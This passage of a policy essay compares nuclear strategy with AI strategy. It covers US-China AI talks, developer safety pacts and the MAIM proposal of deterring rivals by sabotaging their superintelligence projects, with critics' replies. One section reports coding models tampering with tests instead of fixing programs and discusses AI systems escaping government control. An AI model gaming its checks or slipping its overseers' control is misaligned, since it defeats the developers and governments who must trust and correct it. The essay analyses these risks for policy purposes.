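4. AI is changing what states can do to one another, and it works so fast that leaders may have little time to think in a crisis.
5. Nobody has worked out comparable ideas for AI, and rival governments are not discussing them.
6. So governments and scholars should start now, before a disaster makes them.

The argument depends only on the weaker claim that governments did better with the strategists' work than they would have done without it. Kissinger need not have been right about limited nuclear war. The argument also doesn't rely on Schmidt's remark about safety, which would be difficult to support because it is hard to show that any particular doctrine kept the peace.

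Events can overtake only the fifth step, which combines a concept of what AI power is for, a community that studies the question, and talks between rivals. A country can have some of these without the rest. In late 1953 the United States had a concept, massive retaliation, and a small community at RAND and a few universities, but it was not discussing nuclear restraint with Moscow in any useful way.

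### Objections, and Schmidt's interests

Meredith Whittaker and Lucy Suchman objected to the book's whole approach in *The American Prospect* in December 2021. They argued that it made AI sound more mysterious and capable than it was, which drew attention away from the few companies that owned the data and computing power, and that talk of a race with China helped those companies resist regulation. The charge of exaggeration is much less convincing now, given what AI systems can do, but the concerns about corporate power and regulation still stand. In *Intelligence, Artificial and Otherwise*, a critical report on the 2021 talk for The Nation, Doug Henwood recalled that Kissinger had sat on the board of Theranos, a blood-testing company whose technology did not work. That is a fair reason for caution about Kissinger's technical judgement, though the argument above hardly depends on it.

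Schmidt's interests matter more. He made his fortune at Google and chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up to advise on policy. He says its report ran to 756 pages and that about half of its recommendations went into the annual defence act. In December 2025 almamater.at's *Kissinger and the Future of AI* listed him as chair and chief executive of Relativity Space, a rocket company. He has also gone into business making military drones.

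Schmidt's interests bear on some of his advice more than the rest. He has little obvious gain to make from longer decision times or a hotline to Beijing. But at Harvard in November 2024, he and Allison urged countries to rebuild their defences around autonomous systems, a market he is in. In the 2021 talk, he boasted of having ridiculed the European Union's draft AI law, which he thought would kill the industry there, and said the United States should make sure it reached human-level AI first. Wilson similarly criticised the Cold War strategists for seldom giving advice that would have lost the weapons contractors any business.

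### Talks between rivals

Of the three things, talks have changed most since 2021. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. In Lima that November, President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that human beings should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Schmidt's commission had recommended in 2021 that Washington seek this commitment from Beijing and Moscow. The agreement was a single sentence covering only that decision, and it included no way to verify compliance.

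The talks resumed as part of trade consultations. In September 2026 China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue in that setting, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs, but noted that analysts valued the working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

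President Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", and the White House announced that the United States and China would both say "super intelligence" instead. The Chinese State Council's version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still used "AI". The American usage can mislead readers because "superintelligence" normally means AI that surpasses humans in every field of thought, while the administration applies the term to all AI.

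Some people have compared the new channel to the Cold War hotline. Washington and Moscow set up that line in 1963, eighteen years after Hiroshima and only after the Cuban missile crisis had shown them how slowly their messages travelled. By that standard the AI channel is early, as Schmidt had asked. But a hotline is most useful when both sides know what it is for. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using this one.

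Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, described their agreement on television the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him giving two versions of it: that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

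The two versions differ greatly. An officer who approves an attack by a hundred drones and then leaves them to pick their own targets satisfies the second version but breaks the first. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

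The United States and China kept competing throughout the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. The talks can still be sincere, since the United States and the Soviet Union also negotiated while they were building missiles. Kissinger had complained that there was "not even the beginning" of such a relationship with China, but one has now begun.

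### Safety rules for developers

Much of what governments now discuss as AI safety would not count as doctrine, however well it worked. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent, in a speech before the Shenzhen meeting, said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. A company can use these tests to decide whether its product is fit to release, but a government can't use them to decide what to do about a rival that has a dangerous product and intends to use it. Similarly, inspecting a nuclear power station can make it safer without settling when a president should use a nuclear weapon.

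The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November 2026, belongs mostly on the developers' side of this line. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Neither the United States nor China signed.

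Three weeks later Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, proposed a "Manchester Compact", to be negotiated during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes a plan covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States and China, so the compact could reach the governments that matter most. Disclosure might also reduce the mutual ignorance that worried Kissinger. But an agreement on all four subjects would not settle what each government would treat as a threat.

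### A community that studies the question

Kissinger exaggerated in 2021 when he said that nothing like the old seminars existed. Schmidt had just finished running a commission that had a large staff and produced a very long report. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing had been holding unofficial talks on AI and national security since 2019. In October 2026 Brookings was again hosting experts, this time to discuss practical ways to run the new official dialogue, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). There are almost certainly more people working on AI and international security today than there were nuclear strategists in 1960.

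It is harder to see how their work reaches government than it was in 1961, when members of the Harvard-MIT seminar went to work for Kennedy. On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy on AI, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Vice President Vance and Bessent would also belong to it. The task force is to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It may well hear from strategists too, but nobody announced a role for them.

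Kissinger suggested that each government begin with a small institution that would inform its leaders about the dangers and keep in touch with its counterpart abroad. The task force could grow into the American institution. At its launch, Trump said it would help the United States lead. He did not say what powers it would have or who would oversee it, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

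### A concept of what AI power is for

China and the United States have both written a good deal about their ambitions for AI. China's 2017 national plan set the goal of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and its military writers expect an age of "intelligentized" warfare. The White House called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and in January 2026 the Pentagon followed with a strategy for turning the US military into an "AI-first" force. American policy also includes a rule for using autonomous weapons, which requires commanders to exercise appropriate human judgement over the weapons' use of force.

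A strategic doctrine would also have to answer at least two harder questions. If an American agency learned that a Chinese laboratory was months away from a system that could break into any network in the United States, would Washington protest, negotiate, sabotage the project or do nothing? And if the United States built such a system first, what would it do with its lead? Neither government has published an answer to either question. Bessent came closest when he said that keeping American laboratories ahead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. But he didn't say how large the lead must be or what it would allow the country to do, which Kissinger had asked in 2021.

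Massive retaliation does better on this test. It was a poor doctrine, but Nitze and Kaufmann could criticize it because Dulles had said publicly roughly what the bombs were for.

A government might have an AI doctrine and keep it secret, as the National Security Council did with part of its nuclear policy in 1953. But a doctrine can't deter rivals who don't know about it, and Chinese and American officials can't compare doctrines they keep secret from each other.

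AI may need no doctrine of its own to deal with attacks. Governments already have policies for responding to cyberattacks and missile strikes, and they can judge an attack by the damage it does, whether or not AI helped to plan it. Those policies help much less when a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage without having attacked anyone. The best-known attempt to fill that gap is mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), which Schmidt and two co-authors proposed in 2025. Under MAIM, states would deter one another from seizing sole control of superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that attempted it.

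## Where does nuclear reasoning carry over to AI, and where does it fail?

People who work on AI policy would recognise much of the early nuclear strategists' situation. The bomb existed before anyone had settled what it was for, and the 1946 tests on ships, which Brodie criticised, could not answer that question. Similarly, AI developers publish scores for how well a model writes code or finds security flaws, but a government can't use those scores to decide what to do when a rival's model does better.

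Rivals also share an interest in avoiding some outcomes. The Stanford political scientist James Fearon makes this point in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). The United States and the Soviet Union came to see that both would lose if nuclear weapons spread. Fearon thinks the United States and China may have a similar interest in keeping AI-designed biological and chemical weapons away from small groups. He expects these weapons to be harder to police than nuclear ones, because scientists would gain so much from open access to the AI tools that could design them.

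Neither side wants a war that starts by accident. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) suggests adapting the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which Washington and Moscow signed in 1972 to keep close encounters between their navies from escalating. His version would cover military systems that use machine learning. It could help if an unmanned Chinese boat swerved towards an American destroyer and the destroyer's captain had to guess whether a commander or faulty software had steered it.

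AI rivals, like nuclear rivals, have to know where the limits are. Iskander Rehman, a defence analyst, wrote in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute that Washington had no declared policy putting particular AI companies off limits to attack. He thinks strategists will keep returning to the Cold War literature for such problems because he considers it the richest body of strategic thought.

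None of this requires AI to resemble a bomb, and in several important ways it doesn't.

### Counting weapons and seeing breakthroughs

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit submarine missile launchers to 710 for the Americans and 950 for the Soviets. Each side could check the other's total from satellite photographs. The nearest equivalent in AI is computing power, which can also be counted because chips and data centres are physical objects. But in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled American ones and had cost much less to develop, partly because of better algorithms. A count of the company's chips would have understated what it could do.

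Even a perfect count of data centres would not show what they were being used for. The same data centre can switch from running a shopping assistant to running a program for planning cyberattacks within a day. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, say this puts AI in an arms control "dead zone", because inspectors would have to look into a country's commercial and military secrets to learn anything useful. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military AI systems visibly different from civilian ones, for example by running them on distinct hardware.

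The counting problem rules out treaties based on equal numbers, at least for now, but the need for a doctrine remains. American officials wrote theirs in the 1950s even though they were badly overestimating the Soviet bomber force.

AI breakthroughs are also harder to detect than nuclear ones. The Soviet Union secretly tested its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949. Five days later, an American weather plane flying between Japan and Alaska picked up radioactive debris on a paper filter. Further flights confirmed the test, and Truman announced it on 23 September. Rehman notes that some senior officials still didn't want to believe it. He doubts that anything will detect the first superintelligence as those filters detected the bomb, and even the laboratory that builds it may take a while to recognise what it has.

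The filters only showed that a bomb had already gone off. Weeks earlier, the CIA had given mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. Retaliation doesn't require good forecasts, because it comes after an attack that everybody can see. A government that wants to stop a rival's project before it succeeds needs the foresight that American intelligence lacked in 1949. Poor intelligence is therefore a much bigger problem for a doctrine of prevention than for one of retaliation.

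### A weapon or a general-purpose technology

A government with a few atomic bombs and the aircraft to carry them immediately gained a new kind of power. Electricity took decades to have its main effects, because factories had to be redesigned and workers had to learn to use it. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that general-purpose technologies usually spread slowly, and that a country gains more from adopting them widely than from inventing them. In his account, the United States rose in the late nineteenth century mainly because it trained large numbers of ordinary engineers, although Germany led in much of the advanced science.

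If AI follows this pattern, the first country to build a powerful system may get less out of it than people expect. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, raises the related possibility that China might be content to let American companies get there first, then steal or copy the results and use them more effectively. A Chinese government with that plan would have no reason to bomb the American laboratories, because it would want to learn from them.

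Ding's argument works best for economic growth. An intelligence agency that got a system for breaking into foreign networks could use it that day, without waiting for the rest of the economy to reorganise.

This difference comes closest to removing the need for a doctrine. No government has had a strategic doctrine for electricity, and a doctrine for AI in general may make just as little sense. But governments would still need one for the uses of AI that could quickly threaten another state.

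### Private owners and short leads

The Manhattan Project was a secret government program, whereas private companies build today's leading AI models, and some publish the trained model for anyone to download. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compares the heads of these companies to an American president, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. She acknowledges that the comparison is loose, because a chief executive who releases a model isn't attacking anyone, and any harm comes later, when other people misuse it. She quotes two critics of the nuclear analogy who wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that nuclear weapons have no equivalent to "the public release of a generally usable, improvable, and potentially transformative capability".

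This undermines an assumption of Cold War strategists. They didn't worry that a missile company would break the Soviet government's promises about its missiles, but an AI company might break its government's promises about AI. Rehman worries that one could start a conflict by hacking a foreign rival on its own initiative. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. A government that can't restrain its companies has little to offer in talks about the race between superpowers. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that governing AI at home is the harder and more urgent job, as it was with nuclear weapons. Private ownership therefore makes a doctrine more necessary, but the doctrine has to cover companies as well as states.

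AI also changes faster. The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (Wildeford and Delaney, 2025) put China about six months behind the United States in AI. In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (2026), Bracken expects technical advantages to be short-lived because rivals copy or counter each one.

Garrison Moratto takes this as a reason to drop the nuclear model in *Why the nuclear analogy is wrong for artificial intelligence* (2026), an essay distributed by Real Clear Wire. He argues that stability will come only from control "of the continuum", not from a static balance negotiated in the old way. He is right that an agreement tied to today's models would soon be out of date. But his alternative is also a view of what AI power is for, so he rejects the nuclear answer to that question but still accepts that it needs one. A doctrine can last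 longer if it covers actions, such as shutting down another country's electricity, that will matter whichever model carries them out.

It is less clear whether speed is dangerous in itself. Sarah Kreps thinks the riskiest time is a long period in which nobody knows what rivals can do, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, replies in effect that racing makes companies and governments cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on the race being open, but countries that fear losing usually become more secretive.

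### A technology that may not obey

A nuclear missile can malfunction, but it has no goals, whereas an AI system can pursue a goal in ways its owner didn't intend. Coding models told to make a program pass its tests, for example, have sometimes tampered with the tests instead of fixing the program.

Deterrence works by changing what leaders expect to happen to them, so a threat against Beijing does nothing to stop a system that Beijing no longer controls. If a Chinese model broke into an American power company, Washington would have to decide whether China had attacked deliberately or made a mistake. Nuclear strategists did worry about accidents. Horowitz recalls the night in 1983 when a Soviet early-warning system reported an American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly treated the report as a malfunction. But that system only gave bad information to a person, who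 could ignore it.

A doctrine copied from the nuclear one would miss the important danger of an AI system escaping its government's control. Governments still need to decide in advance how they would tell a rival that this had happened, and what help they would accept in stopping the system. They may find this easier to discuss than most military questions, because neither side gains from an AI that nobody controls.

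### MAIM as a test case

MAIM comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* expects that no major power would let a rival gain sole control of superintelligence, because the rival could dominate everyone else or lose control of the system and endanger the world. Any state able to sabotage the project would threaten to do so before it succeeded.

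The clearest trigger for sabotage is what *Superintelligence Strategy* calls an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement and each generation designs the next. Suppose an American company set a huge number of AI systems to this work, and Chinese intelligence found out. China could start by having an insider covertly corrupt the training data to make the next model worse. If that failed, hackers could attack the data centre's cooling or the power station that supplies it. The last steps would be missile strikes on the data centre, and then threats against targets unrelated to AI. The United States could do the same to a Chinese project. Since each side could foresee all this, neither would start a recursion alone, and both would have a reason to negotiate.

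For now, such projects are easy to attack. According to Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, frontier data centres are too big and too hot to bury easily, most laboratories have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Hendrycks and colleagues want the projects to remain vulnerable, and propose that states explain their escalation ladders to one another, build data centres away from cities, and eventually let AI-assisted inspectors check what the data centres are doing.

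The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which is a threat to punish an attack after it happens, MAIM is a threat to stop a project before it is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves compare it to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme.

This changes how reliable the threat has to be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that success is worth 100 to the country attempting it, and that a nuclear attacker who suffers retaliation loses 1,000. The expected result of attacking is 100 × (1 − *q*) − 1,000 × *q*, where *q* is the chance of retaliation, and it turns negative once *q* passes about 9%. Now suppose an AI project costs 10, and a country whose project is sabotaged loses only that. The expected result is 100 × (1 − *p*) − 10, where *p* is the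 chance that sabotage works, and it stays positive until *p* reaches 90%. So a good chance of sabotage may not be enough to deter a country, even though Brodie could say that a good chance of retaliation was.

Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr similarly objected, in a RAND commentary soon after the paper came out, that a country that gives up its AI project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of sabotage is useful even against a country determined to race, because that country must spend heavily on protecting its project. In the example, if protection raised the cost from 10 to 40, sabotage would need only a 60% chance of working. But protection also makes sabotage less likely to work, so the reply holds only if protection is expensive and not very effective.

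### The objections to MAIM

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) focuses on detection. Washington might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service, mistake this for a push towards superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss a new design that needed few chips. Arnold adds that spying to monitor a rival's project is hard to distinguish from spying to copy it. Worst of all, each side may fear that the other is about to strike on bad evidence, and so strike first.

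Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race itself. States will spy on each other's AI projects and prepare to disrupt them whether or not anyone writes about it, and MAIM would add communication and inspections. This is a fair answer to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it doesn't show that governments could detect a recursion in time. David Abecassis has argued that a recursion might take only days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months or years.

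The second dispute is about red lines. Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence work, including an unmistakable event to respond to, and argue that AI development meets few of them. A country can approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which looks worth a war. Kissinger described the same problem with massive retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja propose recursion as the red line, but that line is unclear. If AI systems do 95% of a company's research and a few people approve the results, it isn't obvious whether the company has crossed it.

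They also argue that red lines can be vague. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Mueller partly agrees, because a precise line lets an opponent safely come right up to it. But a recursion, unlike a power grid failure, could begin without any outward sign.

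The third objection is that sabotage could start the war it was meant to prevent. Wildeford and Delaney cite the same American nuclear threat against cyberattacks as a reason China might not dare to sabotage an American project. This is hard for Hendrycks and Khoja to answer, because a threat that deters attacks on the power grid may also deter attacks on a data centre, at least the heavier kinds. Their best reply is that covert, limited sabotage would fall below the threshold for retaliation, and Mueller agrees that some such threshold must exist. But sabotage of that kind is also the least likely to stop a determined government.

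The mildest step on the ladder carries a further risk. Writing about nuclear command systems, Rehman warns that corrupted data could damage whatever keeps an advanced AI acting as its owners intend. If he is right, a saboteur trying to make a rival's model less capable might also make it less controllable.

### Would superintelligence cancel nuclear deterrence?

MAIM assumes that a country left behind would be helpless. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state with sole access to superintelligence might even overcome its rivals' nuclear forces. Bracken describes how part of this could happen, with armed forces combining satellites, drones and hacked phones to track mobile missiles and other targets that survive by moving. An American car insurer can already track its customers in much the same way, using a phone app to learn where they go, how fast they drive and whether a parent or a teenager is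 at the wheel.

Fearon doubts that this would be enough. An attacker would have to destroy nearly all of an enemy's nuclear weapons at the first attempt, using a plan it could never fully test, against a defender that could use decoys and move its weapons at random. In the earlier example of 100 missiles hidden at sea, if AI let the attacker find nine in ten instead of one in ten, ten missiles would survive on average and about five would reach their targets. Few governments would accept losing five cities. Rehman adds that AI will also help the defender hide its weapons.

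If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed country that lost the AI race would still be hard to conquer and would have less reason to risk a war over a data centre. But Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly expected to lose its deterrent might attack anyway, so second-strike capability helps only if leaders trust it. Horowitz similarly predicts that countries confident in their retaliatory forces will be less tempted to hand nuclear decisions to fast and unreliable software.

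Some of MAIM's critics have drawn the opposite lesson from the same history. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) argues that the United States should make its AI industry resilient enough to withstand attacks and should prepare counters to whatever AI-enabled weapons its rivals build. This is close to Wohlstetter's advice about bombers. MAIM is closer to the 1972 treaty in which the superpowers limited their missile defences, leaving their cities exposed so that neither would be tempted to strike first.

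Cold War strategists wanted retaliatory weapons to be safe and cities to be vulnerable, and an AI project could be treated like either one. The government should protect the project if the main danger is that someone attacks it, but rivals will want it left exposed if the main danger is that it succeeds. We can't tell from nuclear history which danger is greater, because that depends on what superintelligence would do for the country that built it.
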